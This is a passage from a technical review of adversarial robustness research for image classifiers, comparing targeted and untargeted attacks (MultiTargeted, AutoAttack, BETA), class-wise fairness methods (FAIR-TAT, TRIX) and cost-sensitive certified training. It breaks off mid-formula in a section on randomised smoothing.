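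For linear classifiers, Gowal and colleagues prove that running one targeted attack per wrong class always finds the largest margin. Each class's margin is a linear function of the input, so gradient steps reach its maximum without getting stuck. An untargeted attack instead maximizes the largest of these margins, which can have separate peaks at different edges of the permitted set, so where the search ends can depend on where it starts. The proof does not extend to deep networks. Gowal and colleagues constructed nonlinear examples where trying each target does better, and others where the untargeted attack does.

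### MultiTargeted

The MultiTargeted attack is ordinary PGD with a different loss at each restart. The first restart maximises z_t − z_y for one wrong class t, the next targets another wrong class, and so on. The attack succeeds if any restart causes an error. MultiTargeted divides the restarts among the classes so that it uses the same amount of computation as an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, 20 restarts allow two for each of the nine wrong classes. When there are many classes, the attacker can limit the targets to those with the highest logits.

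*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest measurement on a single network, a 106-layer model trained on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 unlabelled images from the web. The network's accuracy was 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. Both attacks used margin losses, so the weaknesses of cross-entropy cannot explain the 4.8-point gap.

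Extra computation does not explain MultiTargeted's advantage either. The untargeted attack used 4,000 steps per image (20 restarts of 200 steps), while MultiTargeted used 4,000 for each target class, or 36,000 in all. But when Uesato and colleagues gave the untargeted attack 100,000 steps (1,000 restarts of 100), it did slightly worse than with 4,000. They also plotted the loss around four images on which only MultiTargeted had succeeded. The surface was fairly smooth, but over much of the permitted region it sloped away from the error, as in the one-dimensional example.

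This network may favour MultiTargeted, because it was trained against the untargeted margin attack and may have become especially good at resisting it. But the gap is real, since Croce and Hein later found one too when they attacked what appears to be the same network with their own methods. They measured 62.03% with untargeted attacks and 56.27% with targeted ones.

The choice of attack can also change how large an improvement seems. On a 34-layer network, the unlabelled images raised accuracy over TRADES by 5.07 points under a 20-step untargeted attack (from 57.11% to 62.18%), but by 0.77 points under MultiTargeted (from 52.58% to 53.35%).

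On MNIST, MultiTargeted has no advantage over carefully tuned untargeted PGD. Gowal and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.36% with MultiTargeted and to 88.21% with untargeted PGD.

### Why AutoAttack tries nine targets

AutoAttack contains two attacks that Croce and Hein could have run either way, and they chose the targeted version of both. One is Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. They run it on a loss they call the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

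DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i≠y of z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator gives the largest margin. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can disable the cross-entropy, and the division removes the effect of that scaling. The targeted loss replaces the largest wrong logit with z_t. In the denominator, it subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits instead of the third-largest alone. Without this change to the denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

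The other attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Its untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much memory and computation on ImageNet, while the targeted version needs only the boundary between the true class and one target. Restricting both attacks to the nine wrong classes with the highest logits keeps the amount of computation the same regardless of the number of classes.

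They compared the targeted and untargeted versions of each attack on networks trained with many different defences. Outside MNIST, the targeted version of Auto-PGD caused more errors on 35 of 36 networks, and the targeted version of FAB on 29 of 32. On the 24 CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy was lower under targeted Auto-PGD than under the untargeted version by a median of about 2.8 points and at most 12.48. The targeted attacks had nine runs, one per target class, while the untargeted attacks had five restarts. Uesato and colleagues' experience with 1,000 restarts suggests that four more restarts would not have closed gaps of this size.

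On MNIST, the untargeted version of Auto-PGD did better than the targeted version on six of nine networks, and the untargeted version of FAB did better on eight. Croce and Hein do not explain the reversal. The starting point may matter more than the target class on these networks, and the targeted attacks had only one start per class.

Their results also help separate the effect of the loss from that of the targets. The table gives accuracy under Auto-PGD, with a single run for the cross-entropy loss.

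| Network | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Nine targets, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% |
| An ImageNet network, ε = 4/255 | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 89.75% | 90.57% |

For Wang and Zhang's network, most of the apparent robustness disappears when the loss changes, and trying different targets removes another 6.7 points. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and the ImageNet network, the untargeted attack is stronger with cross-entropy than with DLR, even though DLR had more restarts. So the mismatch between loss and error is severe for some defences and minor for others. Trying different targets strengthens the attack on all four networks outside MNIST.

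AutoAttack still includes an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, partly because that attack did best against networks that make random choices when classifying. But on its own, it left accuracy as much as 89 points higher than the best attack did, while targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network.

### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues argue that the mismatch between loss and error is a flaw in the usual min-max formula for adversarial training, in which the attacker and defender optimise the same loss. Cross-entropy suits the defender because, divided by log 2, it is at least 1 whenever the network is wrong. The average of this scaled loss is therefore an upper bound on the error rate, and the defender can limit errors by lowering it. The bound doesn't help the attacker, because raising it need not raise the error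 rate.

They therefore give each side its own objective:

- Defender: min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ]
- Attacker: δ* maximises the largest m_j(x + δ) over all wrong classes j and permitted δ

Here m_j = z_j − z_y is the margin, as before. Since the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity, the game is not zero-sum. The attacker's problem splits into one smooth problem for each wrong class, and the Best Targeted Attack, or BETA, solves them side by side:

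1. Choose a starting perturbation δ_j for every class j.
2. For each class, compute the gradient of m_j at x + δ_j and take a step that raises m_j. A standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop sets the size of the step.
3. Return each δ_j to the perturbation budget, and each pixel to the valid range of brightness.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, T.
5. Compare the final margins and return the perturbation for the wrong class with the largest one.

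BETA treats each class separately until step 5, so it is close to MultiTargeted with one start per class. Its main new contributions are the theory and its use in training. Robey and colleagues point out that their result covers any classifier, while the earlier theorem covers only linear ones. But their result assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum for every class, which gradient steps on a deep network cannot guarantee. The earlier theorem describes what the search actually finds.

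BETA works very well as a test of finished networks. On nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, 30 steps of BETA left accuracy between 0.03 and 0.17 points above AutoAttack's figure and took about a fifth of the time. Targeted Auto-PGD with 30 steps did equally well or slightly better on every network, so the choice of optimiser seems to matter little once the attacker tries each class.

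### Training with BETA

BETA training uses this attack in the ordinary adversarial training loop. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They tested each network at its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and again at the end of training.

| Training attack | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
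|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint with ten steps, BETA training gives no more robustness to Auto-PGD than PGD training, but 1.7 points more clean accuracy. With 20 steps, it gains 0.9 points of robustness and loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy. The gain in robustness is not much larger than the sampling error on 10,000 images. Robey and colleagues do not give AutoAttack results for these networks, so the figures are hard to compare with those for random targets in the previous section.

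The larger difference is in robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. Between the best checkpoint and the last, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell by 6.5 points with PGD training and by 0.2 with ten-step BETA training. BETA training also loses much less robustness under Auto-PGD, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Under Auto-PGD, the fall for PGD training is only 1.7 points, and the final PGD-trained network has higher accuracy than under 40-step PGD, although Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack.

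Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. However, BETA training differs from PGD training both in replacing the cross-entropy with the margin and in trying every class. Their comparison omits training on an untargeted margin attack, which would separate the two effects. Uesato and colleagues did train on such an attack, and they attribute a gain of about three points over Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training mainly to a much shorter schedule. This is weak evidence that the margin alone does not make long training harmless, because they did not set out to test that.

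### What the search costs

BETA training with K classes and n steps needs 1 + (K − 1)n gradient passes per image, by the count given earlier. The table uses n = 10.

| Wrong classes tried | Passes per image | Multiple of ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, or one target | 11 | 1 |
| 9 (CIFAR-10) | 91 | 8 |
| 99 (CIFAR-100) | 991 | 90 |
| 999 (ImageNet) | 9,991 | 908 |

Running the classes in parallel takes less time but the same amount of computation. Cutting the number of steps reduces the computation, but five-step BETA training still takes 46 passes, about four times as many as ten-step PGD training, and it was 2.9 points less robust under Auto-PGD.

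BETA training also throws most of this work away, because it trains on one perturbation and discards the other eight. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that trains on all of them, weighting the loss for class j by

exp(μ m_j) / Σ_i exp(μ m_i)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and μ controls how strongly the weights favour the largest margin. If two classes are almost equally easy to reach, the network then learns from both. Their published accuracies are for the plain version only.

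### Untargeted attacks with mixed losses

An untargeted attack may gain much of the advantage of trying every target without the extra computation. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switched between losses within one untargeted run. Compared with the corresponding single-loss attacks, combining cross-entropy with a margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

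Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, came much closer to a targeted attack with a smaller change. Their simplest version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy for the gradient computed before the main loop, and DLR after that. One gradient may matter this much because Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget, which can move every pixel to the edge of the permitted range. With cross-entropy, the direction of that step depends on all the wrong classes, while with DLR it depends on only a few logits. Consistent with this conjecture, the reverse order, DLR first and then cross-entropy, was weaker than DLR alone.

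A second version starts with a few extra steps that push the image away from the tenth-ranked class, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely one. The target can change from step to step, and this stage ends when the targets begin to settle. This is an odd start, because lowering the tenth class's logit relative to the true class's does not bring the image closer to being misclassified. Al-Najjar and Jelasity justify it by its results.

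The table gives robust accuracy for 28-layer networks with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. "Mixed" is the second version.

| Data | Cross-entropy | DLR | Mixed | Targeted | Time, mixed | Time, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 275 s | 1,938 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 215 s | 1,241 s |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 742 s | 4,965 s |
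| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 648 s | 3,294 s |

On the twelve networks tested, the mixed attack came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack, except on SVHN, where the gap was 0.7 points. The mixed attack took about as long as an ordinary untargeted attack. The targeted attack took five to eight times as long on the eight networks tested with one restart, and a little under twice as long on the four tested with five.

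### Is there still a case for searching targets in training?

The main argument for searching every target is that untargeted attacks miss errors. If a mixed attack finds almost all of them, a developer could use it in training at 11 passes per image instead of 91. But Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked only finished networks and used 100 steps, while training typically uses about ten. A network could also learn to resist the mixed attack specifically, as the 2016 ImageNet network did with one-step attacks. Attacking each class separately might be harder to defeat this way, but no experiment here tests that.

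The BETA results make the search over targets hard to justify, even without a competing method that needs less computation. Its most distinctive benefit is that training can run to the end without losing robustness, but early stopping provides nearly the same benefit using some held-out images. Under Auto-PGD, the best PGD checkpoint had 44.36% accuracy and the last ten-step BETA checkpoint had 44.12%. The remaining benefit is an extra 1.7 points of clean accuracy, which takes about eight times the computation.

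A developer could also search only the few most probable wrong classes, as AutoAttack does on large datasets. Searching three targets for ten steps each would take 31 passes per image, regardless of the number of classes. With a single target, this method becomes the most-confusing-class rule that Wang and Zhang used in one-step training. Robey and colleagues trained only with the full set of classes, so their results do not show how many targets are needed to get the benefit.

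## Which classes gain and which lose?

The accuracies compared so far are averages over all classes, but accuracy varies widely between classes. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that averages 48% accuracy under attack may classify only 20% of its weakest class correctly. The weakest classes are usually cats and birds, while cars and trucks are among the strongest. Training on random targets seems to help the weakest class on clean images. But the methods that use such targets also change the perturbation budget or the loss, and these changes account for much of the reported gains in robustness.

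### Why the same training leaves classes unequal

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes even in a network trained on equal numbers of images per class and without attacks. Adversarial training widened these differences. According to *GF-Score* (2026), the earlier paper measured gaps of more than 30 points in robust accuracy. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training raises the error on clean images of cats and dogs far more than on clean images of cars and ships, and that it also protects cats and dogs less against attacks.

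Some classes are probably less robust than others mainly because they resemble other classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the classes of a dataset fall into groups, and that attacks easily make a classifier mistake one class for another in the same group. Cats were the most vulnerable class in CIFAR-10.

A made-up example shows how the same attack budget can reduce accuracy more for one class than another. Suppose a network classifies images by a single number that is normally distributed within each class, with standard deviation σ. If the average image of a class is 2σ from the decision boundary, the network classifies 97.7% of that class correctly. If the average is only 1σ away, it classifies 84.1% correctly. An attacker who can move every image 0.8σ towards the boundary lowers these figures to 88.5% and 57.9%, so the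 gap grows from about 14 percentage points to 31.

This calculation keeps the boundary fixed, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training also widens the gap on clean images. One plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore fine details that an attacker could alter. The network can recognise a ship without them, but may need them to tell a cat from a dog.

### FAIR-TAT

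FAIR-TAT, which Medi and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, tries to reduce these differences by choosing targets according to the network's mistakes. Each class has a false-positive score, F, which measures how often the network wrongly assigns images of other classes to it. For an image with true class y, the probability of choosing target t is proportional to that score:

P(t) = F_t / Σ_{j≠y} F_j

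The score depends only on the target class. If the network mislabels images as cats five times as often as ships, attacks on truck images target "cat" five times as often as "ship", whether or not trucks look like cats. The rule therefore favours classes that the network often predicts by mistake, but doesn't account for which classes each image most resembles.

FAIR-TAT also gives each class k its own perturbation budget:

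ε_k = (λ + r_k) · ε

Here r_k is the class's robust accuracy and λ is a constant. With λ = 0.5 and the usual ε of 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy would get a budget of 6.4/255, and one with 80% would get 10.4/255. Weak classes therefore get smaller perturbations. The formula comes from CFA, an earlier method that uses untargeted attacks.

Medi and colleagues compared FAIR-TAT with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network. FAIR-TAT raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.6%, and clean accuracy on the worst class from 67.3% to 73.7%. Average accuracy under PGD fell from 47.9% to 46.7%.

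### Separating the targets from the budget

All the methods in that comparison used per-class budgets, but the budgets differed between methods. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) plot the budgets during training in the supplement to the conference version, and those for targeted attacks are larger. This is presumably because targeted attacks cause fewer errors, which raises r_k and therefore the budget. FAIR-TAT thus changes both the direction and the size of the attacks.

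The supplement also includes runs in which every class keeps the same budget. The table combines these with runs that used per-class budgets. "Uniform" means every wrong class is equally likely to be the target, and "weighted" means the false-positive score sets the probabilities.

| Budget | Attack in training | Clean | Clean, worst class | PGD | PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Untargeted | 84.0% | 66.4% | 45.6% | 16.9% |
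| Constant | Uniform target | 87.3% | 73.8% | 43.6% | 19.0% |
| Constant | Weighted target | 87.3% | 73.2% | 43.5% | 17.7% |
| Per class | Untargeted | 83.5% | 66.8% | 48.2% | 19.6% |
| Per class | Uniform target | 85.0% | 70.9% | 46.2% | 18.4% |
| Per class | Weighted target | 85.5% | 71.3% | 46.6% | 19.7% |

Uniform targets raised clean accuracy on the worst class by 7.4 points with a constant budget, so this gain cannot come from the per-class budget. Adding the per-class budget to uniform targets lowered the worst class's clean accuracy by 2.9 points but raised average accuracy under PGD by 2.6 points. In these runs, the per-class budget mainly recovered average robustness.

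The false-positive score contributed little. Compared with uniform targets, it raised the worst class's accuracy under PGD by 1.3 points with per-class budgets and lowered it by 1.3 points with a constant budget. Results for the worst class vary by one to three points between runs, so neither difference is convincing.

Targets don't clearly make the worst class more robust either. Under PGD, uniform targets raised worst-class accuracy by 2.1 points with a constant budget but lowered it by 1.2 with per-class budgets. The result was more favourable under AutoAttack, where FAIR-TAT with per-class budgets and weighted targets raised worst-class accuracy from 15.4% to 18.7%, while the average fell only from 45.7% to 45.0%. Switching the test from PGD to AutoAttack lowered worst-class accuracy by 4.2 points for the untargeted network and by 1.0 for FAIR-TAT. The untargeted network may have adapted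 to the PGD attack it trained on.

The gain on clean images may come from the weaker attack rather than from having a target, since a weaker attack should move the results towards those of ordinary training. An ordinarily trained network in the supplement had 94.0% clean accuracy and 79.4% on its worst class. On a straight line between that network and the untargeted one with a constant budget, each extra point of average clean accuracy brings 1.3 points for the worst class. Uniform targets raised the average by 3.3 points, so the line predicts a gain of 4.3 points for the worst class. The measured gain was 7.4, but the standard deviation for that network was 2.9. The supplement does not include the obvious control, untargeted training with a smaller budget.

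The method may also help less with other kinds of network. On XCiT-S12, a transformer, FAIR-TAT raised average clean accuracy by 3.1 points but worst-class clean accuracy by only 0.5. Worst-class accuracy under PGD attack rose by 1.5 points. These appear to be single runs, so the small differences could be due to chance.

### Targeted TRADES helps the strong classes

Medi and the same two colleagues reached a different conclusion when they used TRADES. They compared ordinary TRADES with its targeted form, choosing targets uniformly, and plotted accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class. Average clean accuracy was similar, but targeted TRADES did worse on weak classes such as cat and dog, and slightly better on strong ones such as car, airplane and truck. The pattern was the same under PGD, with a test budget of 4/255 instead of the usual 8/255.

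They suggest two reasons. Targeted attacks are weaker, so they protect vulnerable classes less, and random targets help the network separate classes that are already distinct.

This seems to conflict with the FAIR-TAT supplement, in which uniform targets helped the worst class on clean images. The loss function may explain the difference. In standard adversarial training, a weaker attack lets the network recover lost clean accuracy, and weak classes have the most to recover. TRADES leaves less to recover because its loss includes a term for clean images. Levi and Kontorovich's averages fit this explanation, since random targets raised clean accuracy less with TRADES than with standard adversarial training, but neither comparison tested it directly.

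### TRIX mixes the two attacks

Medi and colleagues responded with TRIX, which attacks strong classes towards random targets and weak classes without a target. To decide which classes are weak, it averages the network's predicted probabilities over all the images of each class. Write S_{c,j} for the average probability that images of class c receive for class j. The weight of class c is

w_c = 1 + λ Σ_{j≠c} a_{c,j}

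where

- a_{c,j} = S_{c,j} · S_{j,j} if S_{c,c} < S_{j,j}
- a_{c,j} = −S_{j,c} · S_{c,c} otherwise

Here λ controls how far the weights can move from 1, and is unrelated to the λ in FAIR-TAT's budget. Except in ties, one class in each pair gains what the other loses, so the weights always average 1 over the classes. An example with λ = 1 and a made-up three-class network shows how this works.

| True class | Average probability of cat | Of dog | Of car | Weight | Attack |
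|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 | Untargeted |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.88 | Random target |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Random target |

Classes at or below the average weight get targeted attacks. The network often confuses dogs with cats, but the dog class still counts as strong because the cat class is even weaker and takes weight from it.

For the first 70 passes through the data, TRIX uses the weights only to choose which attack each class gets. It then recomputes them from predictions on attacked images and uses the new weights to scale both the loss on clean images and the perturbation budget. In the example, cats would get a budget of 10.4/255 and cars 6.6/255. FAIR-TAT does the opposite and gives weak classes smaller budgets.

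Medi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the mixture. They place the classes at equal intervals on a line and argue that separating one class from all the others needs larger weights than separating it from one other class. But no linear score can be higher for a middle class than for the classes on both sides, as their condition requires. For a class at the end of the line, the required weight depends only on the nearest class, so adding more distant classes does not increase it. The case for TRIX therefore depends on the experiments.

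### How much of the gain comes from the type of attack?

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer ResNet. Every method in it builds on TRADES. DAFA is an earlier method that also varies the loss weight and budget by class but uses only untargeted attacks.

| Method | Clean | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.17% | 66.21% | 49.74% | 23.11% |
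| CFA | 79.65% | 64.98% | 50.81% | 26.89% |
| FAIR-TAT | 79.45% | 67.98% | 50.32% | 28.13% |
| DAFA | 81.90% | 67.90% | 49.45% | 30.20% |
| TRIX | 82.68% | 69.98% | 49.09% | 32.65% |

TRIX made the worst class 9.5 points more robust than TRADES did, and lowered average robust accuracy by less than one point. But DAFA gained 7.1 points without any targeted attacks. FAIR-TAT gained 5.0 points, and CFA, which FAIR-TAT takes its budgets from, gained 3.8.

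Medi and colleagues also added the parts of TRIX one at a time, testing with PGD. Their results for the worst class are below, arranged by what varies between classes.

| What varies by class | Only untargeted attacks | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither budget nor loss weight | 26.80% | 28.23% |
| Budget | 31.20% | 30.70% |
| Budget and loss weight | 36.50% | 38.90% |

Mixing the attacks alone contributes 1.4 points of the 12.1-point total gain, varying the budget adds 2.5, and varying the loss weight adds 8.2. These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added, but the two kinds of training differ by less than 2.5 points in every row. In the middle row, the mixture does slightly worse. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an accuracy near 30% on one class has a sampling error of about 1.4 points.

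The mixture probably helps a little. Under AutoAttack, TRIX's worst class was 0.7 to 2.5 points more robust than DAFA's on all three architectures tested with CIFAR-10. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, the advantage was about 0.4 points. But a developer trying to protect a weak class would gain much more from changing that class's budget and loss weight than from changing the type of attack.

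It is less clear whether weak classes should get larger or smaller budgets. DAFA and TRIX give them larger ones, and CFA and FAIR-TAT give them smaller ones, yet all four improved accuracy on the worst class under AutoAttack. A larger budget may push the boundary further from cats at the expense of dogs, while a smaller one may let the network keep details it needs to recognise cats. Both effects could be real, and the best budget probably depends on the rest of the method.

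### Two sets of results for FAIR-TAT

FAIR-TAT improves the worst class on CIFAR-10 in both the FAIR-TAT and TRIX experiments, but the tradeoffs differ. The table compares the results on PreActResNet-18, with TRADES as the base method in both.

| Measure | FAIR-TAT experiments: TRADES | FAIR-TAT experiments: FAIR-TAT | TRIX experiments: TRADES | TRIX experiments: FAIR-TAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0% | 81.7% | 82.35% | 79.80% |
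| Clean, worst class | 64.7% | 67.7% | 66.49% | 68.20% |
| AutoAttack | 49.8% | 48.6% | 49.89% | 48.71% |
| AutoAttack, worst class | 18.7% | 20.8% | 23.42% | 27.65% |

FAIR-TAT lowers average clean accuracy by 0.3 points in one set of experiments and 2.6 in the other. Both sets use the same architecture, so that can't explain the difference. The targets probably don't explain it either, because CFA's clean accuracy in the TRIX experiments, 79.97%, was almost the same as FAIR-TAT's. A more likely cause is the weight β on the TRADES penalty, which was 2 in the FAIR-TAT experiments and 6 in the TRIX experiments. A larger β usually lowers clean accuracy. The baselines also differ, because the FAIR-TAT experiments gave ordinary TRADES per-class budgets too.

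The two TRADES baselines have nearly the same average accuracy under AutoAttack, but their worst classes differ by 4.7 points, which is more than FAIR-TAT gained in either set of experiments. Part of the difference may come from the choice of checkpoint. The FAIR-TAT experiments used the last checkpoint. The TRIX paper describes averaging over the last five passes through the data in one place, and reporting the final checkpoint with the highest worst-class robust accuracy in another. The second method would bias the results upward if the researchers used the test images to choose the checkpoint.

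The results also conflict on CIFAR-100. In the TRIX experiments with PreActResNet-18, FAIR-TAT lowered average clean accuracy from 58.33% to 56.63%, clean accuracy on the worst class from 17.51% to 16.24%, and average accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.55% to 23.83%. Robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 1.37% to 1.60%, but each class has only 100 test images, so the gain is about a quarter of an image.

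The original FAIR-TAT experiments avoid this problem by averaging over the worst 10% of classes, so their CIFAR-100 figures are not comparable with those from TRIX. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses the same average, and comparing its results with those from TRIX shows how unstable the rankings are. On the worst 10% of classes, CFA had 34.1% clean accuracy and DAFA had 27.6%. Under the strongest attack, CFA had 3.2% and DAFA had 2.3%. In the TRIX experiments, which count only the worst class, DAFA did better than CFA on both clean and attacked images.

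No independent group seems to have repeated either method. The only published re-run of FAIR-TAT appears to be in TRIX, by the same three researchers. Other groups have compared some of the untargeted alternatives, and their results give reason for caution about PGD evaluations. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) compares its method, CODAT, with BAT, which tries to balance the attacks across classes. BAT nearly matched CODAT's worst-class accuracy under 100-step PGD but fell well behind under AutoAttack and a Carlini–Wagner attack. In the TRIX experiments, BAT's worst class was less robust under AutoAttack than that of ordinary TRADES. TRIX tested the contribution of each of its parts only with PGD, so those contributions could also change under a stronger attack.

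## If only some mistakes matter, is it enough to train against those?

Training against a subset of mistakes makes the most sense when the developer knows which ones an attacker wants. The malware author mentioned earlier, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite error. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) lists other tasks where attackers want only one kind of error, including spam filtering, fraud detection and hate-speech removal.

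With only two labels, the developer narrows the defence simply by not attacking the harmless files during training. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) includes such a defence, which replaces the malware in the training data with versions altered by an evasion attack called MalGuise. The altered files come from attacks on the undefended detector, so they don't change as the new detector learns. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that adding correctly labelled adversarial malware to the training data lowered evasion rates on both of its datasets. But many of its samples fool only the less robust classifiers, so this is weak evidence of how well the training works against a determined attacker.

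### A cost for each mistake

With more than two classes, the developer must specify which mistakes matter and how much. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) does this with a cost matrix C. The entry C_{j,t} is the harm done when an attacker makes the network label an input of class j as class t, and a zero means that the mistake doesn't matter. A constant target corresponds to a matrix with a single nonzero column, and a table of targets corresponds to a matrix with a single nonzero entry in each row. Ordinary robust training treats all off-diagonal entries as equal.

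Here is a made-up matrix for a detector with three labels.

| True class | Labelled ransomware | Labelled adware | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Adware | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and Evans do not run an attack during training. They use an earlier method that computes, for each wrong class t, a number J_t that z_y − z_t cannot fall below under any permitted perturbation. If J_t is positive, no attack within the budget can raise class t above the true class, and the network is certified against that mistake. If J_t is negative, the mistake may or may not be possible, because the bound is cautious. The loss for one input is then, apart from a factor that stops large classes from dominating,

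L(x, y) + α · log(1 + Σ_t C_{y,t} · exp(−J_t))

where the sum runs over the costly targets and α sets the weight of robustness against clean accuracy.

Suppose a ransomware file has J = −0.5 for adware and J = 1 for harmless. If both mistakes cost 1, the second term pushes the adware bound up with a strength of 0.55 and the harmless bound with a strength of 0.12. With the costs in the table, the strengths are 0.26 and 0.58. Training then pushes harder against the label "harmless", which is already ruled out by the certificate, than against "adware", which may still be possible. C · exp(−J) equals exp(−(J − log C)), so raising a cost from 1 to 10 has the same effect as lowering the bound by 2.3.

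Zhang and Evans score a network by its robust cost, which is the sum of the costs of all the mistakes it is not certified against, divided by the number of inputs whose class has any costs. The ransomware file contributes 1 to the sum. If its bound for "harmless" also fell below zero, it would contribute 11, although one attack can produce only one label and so do harm of at most 10. The robust cost can therefore overstate the harm an attacker could do with a single input.

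### Gains over uniform robust training

When every cost is 0 or 1, the score simplifies to the share of relevant test inputs for which the network lacks a certificate against at least one costly mistake. Zhang and Evans compared their method with uniform training, which uses the same kind of bound but treats all mistakes alike. The perturbation budget was 0.2 on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which is a quarter of the usual budget.

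| Data | Mistakes that matter | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 labelled as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | Any other digit labelled as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST | 8 labelled as anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST | Odd digits labelled as anything else | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog labelled as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cat labelled as airplane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
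| CIFAR-10 | Anything else labelled as deer | 16.99% | 3.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dog labelled as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |

The second row is the certified counterpart of training against a constant target. The number of digits without a certificate fell from 198 to 12, out of 8,865. The benefit shrinks as more mistakes matter. For odd digits, where half of the 90 possible mistakes matter, cost-sensitive training removed only about a third of the uncertified cases.

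Training also worked when some mistakes had higher costs than others. To model a forger who alters the digits on a cheque, Zhang and Evans counted only changes to a larger digit and set the cost to the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 costs 64 and turning it into a 2 costs 1. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. On CIFAR-10, they set the cost of mislabelling a vehicle as an animal at ten times the cost of mislabelling it as another vehicle, and the robust cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095.

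Cost-sensitive training did not reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST the clean error stayed near the 3.39% of uniform training, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 31.80% to between 24.80% and 31.55%. But the comparison slightly favours cost-sensitive training, because it had a loss term for clean images and a value of α tuned for each task, while uniform training used only the certified loss. A uniform baseline with the same two advantages would show how much of the gain comes from the costs.

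The scores also count certificates rather than successful attacks, so some of the improvement may come from tighter bounds for the chosen mistakes, with no change in how often an attack would succeed. The scores ignore mistakes with zero cost, which could have become easier to cause. Zhang and Evans describe MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy datasets, and their method works only on small networks.

### Guarantees from random noise

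Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks in work that appeared at a conference in 2025. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and predicts the class that the network returns most often. If p_A is the probability of the true class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

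(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

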